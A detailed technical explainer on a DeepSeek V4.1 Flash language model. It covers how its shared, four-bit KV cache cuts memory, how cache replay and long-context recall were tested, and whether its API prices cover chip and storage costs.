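Tirmazi tested this with eight-layer models of about 14 million parameters that predict rooms in a simple video game. The ordinary transformer and the CED stored 16 vectors per token, a key and a value for each layer, while a YOCO-style model stored two. The CED and the YOCO-style model completed prefill about 1.5 times as fast as the ordinary transformer.

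The tests also measured how well the models recalled rooms the player had visited earlier. Making the upper layers' keys and values from the middle of the network did not reduce recall of rooms visited 32 to 63 moves earlier. Limiting the lower layers to sliding windows did reduce it, and sharing one set of keys and values among the upper layers reduced it further. V4.1 Flash keeps global attention in most of its encoder, but it shares keys and values among its decoder layers, and its memory savings depend on that sharing.

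## How does it cut the memory used during a conversation to a quarter?

V4.1 Flash stores 890 bytes of global KV cache per token, compared with about 3,500 in V4 Flash. It keeps fewer than half as many entries per token, because only four of its 40 layers store global entries of their own. Each entry also takes slightly more than half as much space, mainly because V4.1 Flash stores most numbers in four bits instead of eight.

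### Three ways to shrink a cache

The size of the global cache is a product of three factors:

bytes per token = layers that store entries × entries per token in each layer × bytes per entry

Engineers have worked longest on shrinking the entries. Each layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and an ordinary transformer stores a separate key and value for each head. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and value. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek published in 2024, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers. In V4.1 Flash, all 64 heads use a single entry of 512 numbers as both key and value. Storing each number in fewer bits shrinks the entry further.

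A model can also store fewer entries per token by merging neighbouring tokens. In V4 Flash, about half the layers merged every 4 tokens into one entry, and nearly all the others merged every 128.

The remaining factor is the number of layers that store entries, which is where V4.1 Flash differs most from V4 Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites several earlier attempts to share work between layers. IndexCache reused one layer's choice of entries in other layers, which saved computation but not the memory used to store the entries. You Only Index Once made a single choice of entries for the whole network, which DeepSeek says limits performance. HySparse let some layers reuse the cache of others but still needed layers that read the entire context.

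Reading fewer entries does not make the cache smaller, because the server must keep the entries that one token skips, as the next token may need them. DeepSeek's V3.2 already had sparse attention, in which each token reads only selected entries, but Together AI, a company that hosts open models, points out that the full cache still had to stay in memory.

### How the model selects 512 entries

DeepSeek calls V4.1 Flash's attention method Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2). It combines all three ways of shrinking the cache with sparse attention. A small component called the indexer decides which entries each token reads:

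1. The layer makes global entries from its input. In the encoder, it merges each pair of tokens into one entry, using a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. In the decoder, every token has its own entry.
2. It computes an index key of 128 numbers from each entry. The index key works like a catalogue card, a short description that the indexer can search cheaply.
3. For the token it is processing, the indexer computes 32 short queries, which are lists of numbers to compare with the index keys. It gives every earlier entry a score.
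4. The layer keeps the 512 entries with the highest scores and runs full attention on them, together with the 128 entries in its sliding window.

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 gives the formula for the score of entry *s* for token *t*, and V4.1 Flash's indexer works in a similar way:

score(*t*, *s*) = Σ*ₕ* *w*(*t*, *h*) × max(0, *q*(*t*, *h*) · *k*(*s*))

Here *k*(*s*) is the index key, *q*(*t*, *h*) is the query of indexer head *h*, and *w*(*t*, *h*) is the weight that the current token gives that head. The dot product is large when the query and key match. The formula replaces negative dot products with zero, so a mismatch in one head does not cancel a match in another.

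The indexer does 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications to score one entry. Full attention to the same entry takes 65,536, because all 64 heads use its 512 numbers twice, once as a key and once as a value. The indexer can therefore search the whole context with a sixteenth of the multiplications that full attention would take.

CSA2 is also simpler than the version in V4, where each merged entry drew on eight tokens and overlapped with its neighbour. V4 also computed index keys separately from the entries. DeepSeek removed the overlap and now derives the index keys from the entries. LMSYS explains that if the input has an odd number of tokens, an encoder layer that stores entries has to hold the last token until the next one arrives to pair with it. The sliding window covers that token in the meantime.

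### What each layer computes and what it reuses

DeepSeek assigned each CSA2 layer one of three fixed modes. Every layer computes its own query and sliding-window entries, so two layers that read the same global entries can still get different information from them.

| | Full | Reindex | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and sliding-window entries | Computes its own | Computes its own | Computes its own |
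| Global entries and index keys | Computes and stores its own | Reads those of an earlier layer | Reads those of an earlier layer |
| Choice of 512 entries | Makes its own | Makes its own | Uses an earlier layer's choice |
| Number of layers | 4 | 4 | 30 |

A Reindex layer adds nothing to the global cache, but it searches the shared index keys with its own queries. The model can therefore look up one passage at layer 25 and another at layer 29 without storing the text twice. Reuse layers also add nothing to the cache, and they skip the search too.

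The 40 layers have the following arrangement:

| Layers | Tokens per entry | First layer of each group | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No global attention | – | – |
| 3–8, 9–14 and 15–20 (encoder) | 2 | Full | 5 Reuse |
| 21–24 (decoder) | 1 | Full | 3 Reuse |
| 25–28, 29–32, 33–36 and 37–40 (decoder) | 1 | Reindex | 3 Reuse |

Only layers 3, 9, 15 and 21 store global entries (layers 2, 8, 14 and 20 in vLLM, which counts from zero). The whole decoder uses layer 21's entries.

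Without sharing, each of the 18 encoder layers would store half an entry per token and each of the 20 decoder layers would store one, for a total of 29. With sharing, the model stores 2.5 entries per token. This saving allowed DeepSeek to merge far fewer tokens than in V4 Flash and still have a smaller cache. In the decoder, the model can now select a single token from anywhere in the context, whereas the smallest unit V4 Flash could select was an entry that blended several tokens.

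### Where the 890 bytes come from

DeepSeek's configuration is detailed enough to reproduce its figure of 890 bytes. The breakdown below is this reference's own calculation. The four storing layers hold 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token, and each entry takes up 356 bytes:

| Part of the entry | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Main numbers | 512 × 4 bits | 256 |
| Scales for the main numbers | 1 byte for every 16 numbers | 32 |
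| Index key | 128 × 4 bits | 64 |
| Scales for the index key | 1 byte for every 32 numbers | 4 |
| **Total** | | **356** |

Multiplying 2.5 by 356 gives exactly 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. The last row is the least certain, because it assumes that the stored index keys follow the standard layout of their format, MXFP4. If they had a scale for every 16 numbers instead, the total would be 900 bytes, so the exact match supports the assumption.

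The same method gives about 3,500 bytes per token for V4 Flash. Of its 43 layers, 41 have global attention and store their own entries. These layers alternate between merging 4 tokens into each entry and merging 128. If the first one merges 4, then 21 layers merge 4 and 20 merge 128. According to notes on V4 by the blogger yiliu30, vLLM stores each main entry in 584 bytes: 448 eight-bit numbers, 64 sixteen-bit numbers, and 8 bytes of scales and padding. Layers that merge 4 tokens also need a 68-byte index key per entry.

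| | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that store global entries | 41 | 4 | 10.3-fold |
| Entries per token, all layers | 5.4 | 2.5 | 2.2-fold |
| Average bytes per entry, with index key | 650 | 356 | 1.8-fold |
| Bytes per token | About 3,500 | 890 | 3.9-fold |

The result matches DeepSeek's claim of roughly a quarter. Neither change alone would have cut memory use that much. If it had kept V4 Flash's larger entries, V4.1 Flash would need about 1,630 bytes per token, nearly half as much as V4 Flash.

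### Why the model trained with four-bit storage

Four bits can represent only 16 codes. In the format DeepSeek chose, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every group of 16 numbers also has a scale, and the chip multiplies the codes by that scale when it reads them back. For example, if the largest number in a group is 3, a scale of 0.5 makes the available sizes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The model then stores 1.3 as 1.5 and 0.1 as 0.

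A model trained without these rounding errors may perform badly when they are introduced. DeepSeek therefore used quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during post-training so that the weights can adjust to it. DeepSeek reports that the four-bit cache degrades performance only marginally.

Rounding makes training harder, because training relies on calculating how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error. A tiny change usually leaves a rounded number unchanged, so the calculated effect is zero. LMSYS says its training software for V4.1 uses a common solution, which is to round the numbers when the model runs but ignore the rounding when calculating how to change the weights.

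DeepSeek's format resembles Nvidia's NVFP4 but omits NVFP4's second scale, which covers all the numbers together. That scale helps when numbers vary over a very wide range. In V4.1 Flash, a normalization step keeps every number in an entry below about 22.6, and the largest that DeepSeek observed in training was around 10. The format can represent numbers up to 2,688 without the extra scale, and DeepSeek measured no loss of accuracy from leaving it out.

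Storing the main entries in four bits saves memory but not computation, because the chip converts them back to a more precise format before it runs attention. This conversion also lets the method work on chips that cannot multiply four-bit numbers. The indexer does calculate in four bits. DeepSeek chose the industry standard MXFP4 for the indexer's queries and keys because more kinds of chip support it, although other formats were more accurate in DeepSeek's tests.

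Sliding-window entries stay at eight bits because DeepSeek found them sensitive to rounding. Keeping them more precise uses little extra memory, since each layer holds only the last 128. If an entry takes up 584 bytes, as in V4 Flash, all 40 layers together need about 3 megabytes per conversation.

### What a server needs in practice

For short conversations, those 3 megabytes are larger than the savings. The global cache of V4.1 Flash reaches 3 megabytes only when the context has about 3,400 tokens. The table includes the sliding-window entries of both models, again at 584 bytes each.

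| Context | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 6.7 MB | 3.9 MB | 1.7-fold |
| 10,000 tokens | 38 MB | 12 MB | 3.2-fold |
| 100,000 tokens | 355 MB | 92 MB | 3.9-fold |

A company that runs the model itself may also need more than 890 bytes per token. According to vLLM's guide, 38.5 gibibytes (41 gigabytes) of cache space per Nvidia H200 chip hold about 20 million tokens, or roughly 2,070 bytes per token. At 890 bytes, the same space would hold 46 million tokens. With records of 448,000 tokens each, that would be enough for about 100 coding agents instead of 44. Part of the difference may come from precision, because vLLM's settings for newer Nvidia chips store the cache at eight bits. vLLM advises users to measure before assuming that a given workload will fit.

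V4.1 Flash saves memory overall only when a server handles many long conversations, because its weights are larger. Its download is 351 gigabytes larger than V4 Flash's, and its smaller cache saves about 2,600 bytes per token of context. At DeepSeek's cache sizes, one copy of the model uses less total memory than V4 Flash only when it holds more than about 134 million tokens of context, or some 300 of those agents. Moving the Engram tables to host memory lowers the threshold to about 130 agents by the same calculation, counting only memory on the chips. In LMSYS's tests on four GB300 chips, moving the tables left 36% more space for the cache, with similar output speed.

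### How the cache compares with earlier DeepSeek models

DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash's global cache is 437 times smaller per token than that of its first model, DeepSeek V1. This implies that V1 needed about 389,000 bytes. The larger version of that model, with 67 billion parameters, had 95 layers. Each stored a key and a value of 128 numbers for eight groups of heads, at two bytes per number:

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer, and 95 × 4,096 = 389,120 bytes per token

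Dividing by 890 gives 437.2, so the claim is correct for that version. V4.1 Flash stores 38 times fewer entries per token, and each entry is 11.5 times smaller.

| Model | Global cache per token | Compared with V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V1 (67 billion parameters) | 389,120 bytes | 437 times |
| V3.2 | About 50,000 bytes | 56 times |
| V4 Pro | About 5,000 bytes | 6 times |
| V4 Flash | About 3,500 bytes | 4 times |
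| V4.1 Flash | 890 bytes | – |

The figures for V3.2 and V4 Pro are estimates based on Hugging Face's ratios for a million-token context, where V4 Flash needs 7% as much cache as V3.2 and V4 Pro needs 10% as much. The cache shrank about 14-fold from V3.2 to V4 Flash, a much larger reduction than from V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash.

The 437-fold figure is partly due to V1's unusual depth. A 40-layer model with V1's kind of attention would need 163,840 bytes per token, or 184 times as much as V4.1 Flash. The 184-fold figure better measures how much memory the new attention design and storage format save.

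### How the hierarchical indexer narrows the search

With sparse attention, each token reads a fixed number of entries, but the indexer still has to score every entry in the context. At a million tokens, this scoring becomes a large part of the computation. DeepSeek reduces it by using a hierarchical indexer in the decoder, which lets later layers search only the most promising parts of the text.

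Layer 21 scores all earlier positions and selects its own 512 entries from them. It also divides the positions into blocks of eight and gives each block the highest score of any position in it. The 2,048 highest-scoring blocks form a pool of 16,384 candidates. The four Reindex layers, 25, 29, 33 and 37, then choose their 512 entries only from this pool. A position with a low score at layer 21 can still enter the pool if another position in its block has a high score.

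LMSYS adds that the pool always includes the block with the newest position and excludes nothing until the context exceeds 16,384 positions. The table shows how many entries the model has to score for each output token with a million-token context.

| Method | Entries scored per output token |
|---|---|
| Every layer with global attention runs its own indexer | 29 million |
| Only Full and Reindex layers run an indexer | 6.5 million |
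| Reindex layers also search only the pool | 2.6 million |

The drawback is that a later layer cannot recover a passage that layer 21 left out of the pool. At a million tokens, the pool holds only 1.6% of all positions. DeepSeek introduced this restriction during post-training and applies it the same way when the model is in use, so the later layers learned to work within it.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* acknowledges that selection errors in CSA2 could reduce the model's abilities in cases DeepSeek has not tested, although its internal tests found no systematic decline. The published long-document scores do little to rule this out. Before post-training, V4.1 Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of questions about long texts, compared with 44.7 for V4 Flash and 51.5 for V4 Pro. V4.1 Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4 Flash and trained on more text, which could hide a loss from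 the smaller cache. DeepSeek also added the candidate pool and the four-bit storage of main entries later, in post-training, so the scores don't reflect their effects.

### Why long contexts add little computation

DeepSeek calculates that the computation for each output token rises by a quarter when the context grows 256-fold, from about 4,000 to one million tokens. It weights operations by their precision, counting a sixteen-bit operation as 1, an eight-bit operation as 0.5 and a four-bit operation as 0.25.

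A rough calculation from the configuration gives a similar result, counting an eight-bit operation as half a sixteen-bit one and a four-bit operation as a quarter. The 16 billion active parameters require about 32 billion operations per output token, which count as 16 billion if they run at eight bits. Attention to 640 entries in each of 38 layers adds about 3.2 billion at sixteen bits. Once the context has a few thousand tokens, only the indexers' work keeps growing. At a million tokens, they compute 2.6 million scores, which take about 21 billion four-bit operations and count as 5.3 billion. This raises the total by about 27%, compared with about 69% without the candidate pool.

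This result depends heavily on the low weight given to four-bit operations. If every operation counted equally, the same calculation would give a rise of about 60%. The model's speed also depends on how quickly the chip can read its memory. With a million tokens of context, the chip has to read about 174 megabytes of index keys for each output token, but less than 6 megabytes of main entries. Most of the 890-megabyte cache goes unread at any given step, but stays in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that it is available for later tokens.

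## How does it cut stored memory to an eighth, and what could go wrong?

V4.1 Flash stores its caches in about an eighth of the SSD space that V4 Flash needed. DeepSeek stopped keeping sliding-window data on the SSD, which roughly halves the space, and the remaining global cache is a quarter of its former size. The drawback is that the sliding-window data is sometimes missing when a conversation resumes, so the model rebuilds it approximately. Nobody outside DeepSeek appears to have published a test of how this affects the answers.

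### What V4 kept on its drives

A provider stores KV caches so that later requests can reuse them, but it can't know whether the next request will come in seconds or days. For V4, DeepSeek installed enough SSD storage to keep caches for more than 72 hours under typical workloads, and deleted the least recently used ones first.

DeepSeek stored the global cache for the whole text. It also stored the sliding-window entries for the last 128 tokens of each prompt, so that a user could ask for a new answer, and for the last 128 tokens of each output, so that the conversation could continue.

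According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the sliding-window data took up nearly half the space. The window covers only 128 tokens, but V4 stored them uncompressed in every layer and saved new copies with every request. Each copy is useful only for continuing from one exact point, usually within minutes, and the next turn makes it obsolete. A global cache, by contrast, can be useful days later, when someone asks another question about the same repository.

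DeepSeek had considered storing no sliding-window data for V4 and recomputing it when needed. Exact recomputation means reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer, or 43 × 128 = 5,504 tokens for V4 Flash. When an agent received a 1,500-token tool result, the model would first have had to reprocess more than three times that much old text. DeepSeek found that this took too much computation in production.

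### Where the eighth comes from

If sliding-window data takes up half the space, the calculation is simple:

½ (only global data remains) × ¼ (global data per token) = ⅛

The cache sizes from the previous section give a similar result for the 200-step coding task. One copy of V4 Flash's sliding-window data takes up 3.2 megabytes, at 584 bytes per entry.

| Stored by the end of the task | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash |
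|---|---|---|
| Global cache for 448,000 tokens | 1.6 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Sliding-window data, two copies per step | 1.3 GB | None |
| Total | 2.9 GB | 0.4 GB |

The total falls to about a seventh. Sliding-window data makes up 45% of the V4 Flash figure, which is consistent with DeepSeek's "nearly half". A provider that handled a thousand such tasks a day and kept each cache for three days would need 1.2 terabytes of storage instead of 8.6.

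The reduction depends on how much text each step adds, because V4 stored the same amount of sliding-window data for every step, regardless of length. By the same calculation, the storage for each new step falls about 18-fold if the step adds 500 tokens, but only about fourfold if it adds 20,000. The reduction to an eighth is therefore an average for DeepSeek's own mix of customers.

### What DeepSeek stores now, and for how long

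DeepSeek now keeps the two kinds of data in different places. The global cache stays in the persistent KV cache for at least 72 hours. The technical report calls this a guaranteed lifetime, but DeepSeek's older customer guide does not guarantee cache hits.

The sliding-window data goes into a shared pool made from 10% of each machine's ordinary memory. The data expires after a few minutes, which frees space for new conversations. DeepSeek says the pool is large enough for the vast majority of active sessions.

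A rough estimate suggests this is plausible. DeepSeek stores only the encoder's sliding-window entries, because the model rebuilds the decoder's entries for every request. Twenty layers with 128 entries of 584 bytes each come to 1.5 megabytes per conversation. A server with 2 terabytes of memory would contribute 200 gigabytes, enough for about 130,000 conversations.

If a programmer returns to a coding agent after an hour, the server will usually find the global cache but no sliding-window data. DeepSeek handles this case with the encoder form of bounded replay:

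1. The server loads the global cache for all the earlier text.
2. The model runs the last 128 of those tokens through the encoder again, together with the new text.
3. For the 128 old tokens, it makes only new sliding-window entries and leaves their stored global entries unchanged.
4. For the new text, it makes both kinds of entry.

Exact recovery would take 20 × 128 = 2,560 old tokens. The table shows the difference at the last step of the coding task, when 1,500 of the 448,000 tokens are new. As before, one step of computation is one token passing through one layer, and every row includes 2,560 steps in the decoder.

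| What the server finds | Tokens through the encoder | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global cache and sliding-window data | 1,500 | 32,560 |
| Global cache only, with bounded replay | 1,628 | 35,120 |
| Global cache only, with exact recovery | 4,060 | 83,760 |
| Nothing | 448,000 | 8,962,560 |

Bounded replay adds 8% to the work of a complete cache hit, while exact recovery would multiply that work by 2.6. Because bounded replay adds so little work, DeepSeek can let the sliding-window data expire.

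### Why the same prompt can lead to different internal states

As in the decoder form, local attention cannot reach tokens before the start of the replay. For example, if the cached text ends at position 10,000, the replay starts at 9,873. The first new token, at position 10,001, has a full window, but the entries in it come from tokens whose own windows were cut short in the layers below.

The effect can spread by up to 127 tokens per layer. Over 20 layers, it can reach about 2,400 tokens into the new text, which is more than the coding agent adds in one step. It can also reach later tokens through global attention. These are theoretical limits, and as with the decoder form, the real reach is probably much shorter.

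The model's internal states therefore depend on where the cached text ended. Suppose two people send the same 12,000-token prompt. The server has nothing stored for one person's prompt, so it processes all of it. For the other's, it finds the global cache for the first 10,000 tokens but no sliding-window data, so the model computes slightly different keys and values for the last 2,000. Most answers would probably be the same, but a small difference can decide a close choice between two words, which can change the rest of the answer.

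The differences may also last. The model computes the new text's global entries from the approximate states, and if DeepSeek stores those entries like any others, later requests will reuse them for days. An agent that often waits an hour between steps could collect many such joins in one record. DeepSeek does not say whether it tested repeated replays.

### What DeepSeek has published about the loss

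DeepSeek says it confirmed in experiments that the encoder form of replay barely affects response quality. It names no benchmark and gives no scores with and without replay, so outsiders cannot tell how small the effect is or how long the test conversations were. DeepSeek mentions simulating replay during post-training only for the decoder form.

Its published benchmark results don't fill the gap. The only long-context test in the technical report is LongBench-V2, which DeepSeek ran before post-training. It has one question per text, so the model would rarely need to resume an old cache. The coding-agent tests involve up to 500 steps, but in an automated test the next step usually comes within minutes, when the sliding-window data would still be in the pool. DeepSeek doesn't report whether or how often replay occurred in these tests.

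LMSYS describes bounded replay as an approximation whose quality has to be measured. Its SGLang software leaves the encoder form off by default, and operators who turn it on have to give up speculative decoding, which speeds up output by drafting several tokens at once and checking them together. LMSYS's published AIME comparison covers only the decoder form.

DeepSeek itself names two ways in which the new design could fail in situations it has not tested:

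- **Selection errors in CSA2.** If the indexer passes over the entry that contains the answer, the model responds as if that passage were not in the text.
- **Errors where a cache resumes.** The text is all there, but the approximate states after the join could lead the model to misread what follows.

DeepSeek acknowledges that no finite set of tests can cover every case. It plans more stress tests of these two weaknesses and says it will monitor real use. Neither kind of failure would produce an error message, so a user would see only a wrong or incomplete answer.

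### How well the model finds facts in long texts

One independent test is relevant to selection errors. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) filled texts of 512 to 512K tokens with pairs of unrelated words, such as "yet:vector", with about one pair per 16 tokens. They then gave the model the first word of a pair and asked for the second. For each length, they used eight texts and asked 192 questions about pairs near the beginning, middle and end. V4.1 Flash had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason first.

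The table gives the results for the October 17 update. The middle column shows how much of the text fits in the decoder's pool of 16,384 candidate positions.

| Length of text | Share of positions in the pool | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16K tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 32K | 50% | 97.9% |
| 64K | 25% | 95.8% |
| 256K | 6% | 80.7% |
| 512K | 3% | 66.1% |

The launch version scored 98.4% at 32K and 57.8% at 512K. Each length was tested on only eight texts, so part of the gap between the two versions at 512K may be chance.

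These results are reassuring up to 64K tokens. The pool already leaves out half the positions at 32K, yet accuracy hardly falls. V4.1 Flash did far better than its predecessor despite the smaller cache. At 32K, the April version of V4 Flash scored 55.7% and the July version 25.5%. GLM-5.3, a larger open model from Z.ai, scored 86.5%. The prompts and answer limits differed somewhat between models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points between V4.1 Flash and V4 Flash. A more likely reason is that V4 Flash's blended entries make single words hard to recover.

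At 512K, half the advertised context, the updated model got a third of the answers wrong. Selection errors would produce this pattern, since a text of that length contains about 32,800 pairs, twice as many as there are places in the pool. But Tao and colleagues did not record which entries V4.1 Flash selected, so the model may also have selected the right pair and misread it. The longest texts were also harder because the researchers ran out of distinct words and had to use some as the first word of one pair and the second word of another. They also changed how the model processed its input from 64K upwards.

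Few real documents consist of thousands of interchangeable pairs, and a model that can reason or search a file with tools may do better. Long server logs and tables of product codes are fairly similar, though, and the test is a reason to check the model's recall of such material beyond about 64K tokens. The test does not cover lengths between 512K and the full million tokens.

### Tests of resumed caches

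Tao and colleagues restored the sliding-window data along with the global cache, so their results don't cover bounded replay. Other tests are more relevant, but none compares answers with and without the encoder form.

vLLM saved V4.1 Flash's caches to ordinary memory and to disk, and loaded them again, in the disk tests after restarting the server. In all six trials, the answers matched those from a fresh start, including the written reasoning. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* guide also reports 31 correct answers out of 32 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The context limit was 16,384 tokens, too short for the candidate pool to exclude anything, and the guide doesn't say whether the software reloaded the sliding-window data or rebuilt it.

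Even a complete cache doesn't always reproduce the same answer. When Tao and colleagues used SGLang to reload the July version of V4 Flash's own caches, 478 of 585 answers fully matched those from a fresh start. Average scores fell by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In a more tightly controlled setup, the answers were identical, so the differences probably came from the serving software rather than the stored data. A test of bounded replay would also need to measure this variation, because researchers could otherwise mistake it for an effect of the replay.

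The same researchers also ran the October version of V4.1 Flash on caches made by the launch version. This changes the stored data differently from bounded replay, but it shows how accurate the model remains when its cache differs from the one it would have produced. Up to 32K tokens, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal. At 128K, 256K and 512K, it was 5.2, 8.3 and 4.7 points lower. A replay test on short conversations could therefore miss a loss that appears only in long ones.

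Resuming a cache has already exposed an ordinary software bug, though one that is easy to notice. According to vLLM, its pre-October 13 versions for AMD chips crash at the first cache hit because they don't limit the replay window.

HelixML's engineers run open models on their own servers, but they had not yet tried this one when they published their post *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* on launch day. The post recommended a simple experiment in which the model is given the same long tasks with no cache, with a complete cache, and with only the global cache. Only the last condition requires the encoder form of bounded replay, and no results for it appear to have been published by early December.

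## Does the low price reflect lower costs?

DeepSeek's prices for V4.1 Flash probably cover the cost of running it, even off-peak. At the speeds DeepSeek reports, chip rental costs roughly 3 cents per million new input tokens, for which it charges 15 cents, and about 15 cents per million output tokens, for which it charges 60. These costs are outside estimates. As of early December 2026, DeepSeek has published revenue figures for the model but no cost accounts.

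### Two explanations for the price

DeepSeek says the model lets it serve more users at a lower cost, and that it passes the savings on. It may instead be selling below cost to win customers, which its recent funding would allow.

If the low price reflects lower costs, an hour of chip time should earn more than it costs, and other companies hosting the same open weights should be able to charge similar prices without losing money. Neither should be true if DeepSeek is selling below cost. The August price rise is some evidence against the idea that DeepSeek is accepting losses to gain market share.

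Slow service can also keep a price down. In 2025, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek made its earlier models cheap partly by serving many users at once on each chip, which made every user wait longer.

### How the design gets more work from each chip

Serving many users at once cuts costs because their conversations can share the work of reading the model's weights from memory. The chip has to do this at every step of decode, whether it is writing the next token for one conversation or a hundred. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that larger batches raise a chip's total output and lower the cost per token, but each user gets tokens more slowly.

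A mixture of experts needs especially large batches. Each token goes to only 6 of a layer's 384 experts, so in a batch of 64 tokens each expert receives one on average. The chip then has to read all of an expert's weights to process a single token. With 6,400 tokens, it processes about 100 for each expert it reads.

The size of the KV cache limits batch size. In vLLM's example, cache space that could hold about 100 coding agents with V4.1 Flash would hold only 26 with V4 Flash.

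Faster prefill leaves more chip time for other requests. *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, an article by 龙, reports DeepSeek's maximum speeds as 80,000 new input tokens or 16,000 output tokens per second per chip. It also describes a traffic model in which Zephyr, an investment researcher who posts on X, assumed that 97% of all tokens are cache hits, 2% are new input and 1% are output. With that mix, new input takes up 29% of chip time and output 71%. If prefill took twice as long, the same traffic would need 29% more chips. The Causal Encoder-Decoder saves less than that, because its measured speed-ups were below twofold.

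### Engram: a large table that needs little chip time

Each token uses very few of Engram's 196 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, there are two Engram modules, at layers 2 and 15. Each one works as follows:

1. It takes the last two, three and four tokens of the text.
2. It applies eight hash functions to each of these three runs. A hash function turns a run of tokens into a row number in a table of about 16 million rows.
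3. It fetches the 24 rows, each with 256 numbers, and combines them.
4. A learned gate decides how strongly the result affects the hidden state in the current context.

The table sizes account for the parameter count:

2 modules × 3 run lengths × 8 tables × 16 million rows × 256 numbers ≈ 197 billion

Possible runs of tokens far outnumber the rows, so unrelated runs sometimes share a row. Each table has a slightly different size, so two runs are unlikely to share all eight rows. The gate can also reduce the effect of a result that doesn't fit.

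For each token, the model reads 48 rows across both modules, about 12 kilobytes, from tables that take up 203 gigabytes. A chip generating 16,000 tokens per second therefore needs only about 0.2 gigabytes of table data per second, which ordinary server memory can easily supply. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the server can work them out in advance. It fetches the rows for the first module while the chip computes layer 1.

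Moving the tables to host memory frees space for larger batches. In LMSYS's test, the move barely affected output speed or the wait for the first token, and all 28 answers matched. The result depends on the server's setup, because random reads from such large tables can be slow unless the operating system manages memory in large blocks.

### DSpark: drafting five tokens and checking them together

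DSpark is V4.1 Flash's method of speculative decoding. A small network drafts five tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. The main model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own, so each pass produces one to six tokens.

The drafting network has only three layers and uses only the last 128 tokens of text. According to vLLM's guide, each layer has 128 experts, three of which process each token. The network predicts all five positions at once, and a small component adjusts each prediction based on the drafted token before it. Another component estimates how likely the main model is to accept each drafted token.

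Suppose the main model accepts each drafted token with probability *p*, provided that it accepted the ones before. The average number of tokens per pass is then:

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵

This gives 3.7 tokens if *p* is 80%, but only 2.0 if *p* is 50%. In the second case, the fifth drafted token is accepted only 3% of the time, so checking it is usually wasted work. This waste hardly matters on a quiet server, but on a busy one it takes computation away from other users. DSpark therefore decides how many tokens to check for each request, based on their estimated chances of being accepted and the current load. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that this raised throughput by 6% in live use compared with always checking five tokens. The total gain from speculative decoding is probably much larger.

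### What an hour of chip time earns

On October 20, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve the model, along with some operating figures. One cluster processes 155 trillion tokens per day, which at off-peak prices would bring in $38 per chip per hour.

The figures are consistent if the traffic resembles Zephyr's model, in which nearly all input is cached. Off-peak, that mix of tokens sells for an average of 1.19 cents per million, so 155 trillion tokens bring in about $1.85 million a day. At $38 per chip-hour, this implies a cluster of about 2,000 chips.

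Comparing revenue with costs requires a price for the chips. 龙 puts the rent for a top chip outside China at $2 to $4 per hour. 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) gives a monthly rent of 335,000 yuan for a machine with Nvidia's B200 chips, or about $8.60 per chip-hour with the usual eight chips per machine. The article is a weak source because it reports one of DeepSeek's revenue figures as a cost, but its higher rent gives a more cautious estimate.

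| Per million tokens | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time at maximum speed | 12.5 seconds | 62.5 seconds |
| Chip rent at $4 per hour | 1.4 cents | 6.9 cents |
| Chip rent at $8.60 per hour | 3.0 cents | 14.9 cents |
| DeepSeek's off-peak price | 15 cents | 60 cents |

According to Zephyr, live service reaches about 80% of the maximum speed, which would raise these costs by a quarter. The prices would still be more than three times the rent.

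An earlier outside estimate is in the same range. SemiAnalysis estimated that output from the older DeepSeek V4 cost $0.156 per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 chips, at 50 tokens per second per user, according to The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). The Context doesn't specify whether this was V4 Flash or V4 Pro.

Zephyr estimated a gross margin of 84% to 96%, based on chip costs of $1.50 to $6 per hour. At $8.60 per hour, the margin would be 77%. Chips are the only cost included in these estimates.

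### What the estimates leave out

Storage is the largest missing cost because the model depends so heavily on its cache. 卜 reports that DeepSeek keeps the global cache in a separate storage system of about 100 pebibytes (113 million gigabytes), where data is kept for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots. The system has delivered up to 10 tebibytes per second. At 890 bytes per token, one cluster's cache hits would require about 1.5 terabytes per second on average. V4 Flash's larger cache would require about four times as much. The smaller cache therefore reduces the network and drive speed needed, as well as the storage space.

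DeepSeek has not published what this storage costs. In Zephyr's traffic model, cache hits account for $9 of the $38 in revenue. Even if storage cost the full $9, the remaining $29 would be more than three times a chip rent of $8.60.

Unpaid use matters more. 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* points out that the $38 is what the traffic would earn if DeepSeek billed all of it at list prices. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how much of the traffic is paid, and its chat app is free. At 腾讯科技's hypothetical all-in cost of $10 per chip-hour, DeepSeek would break even if customers paid for about 26% of the traffic.

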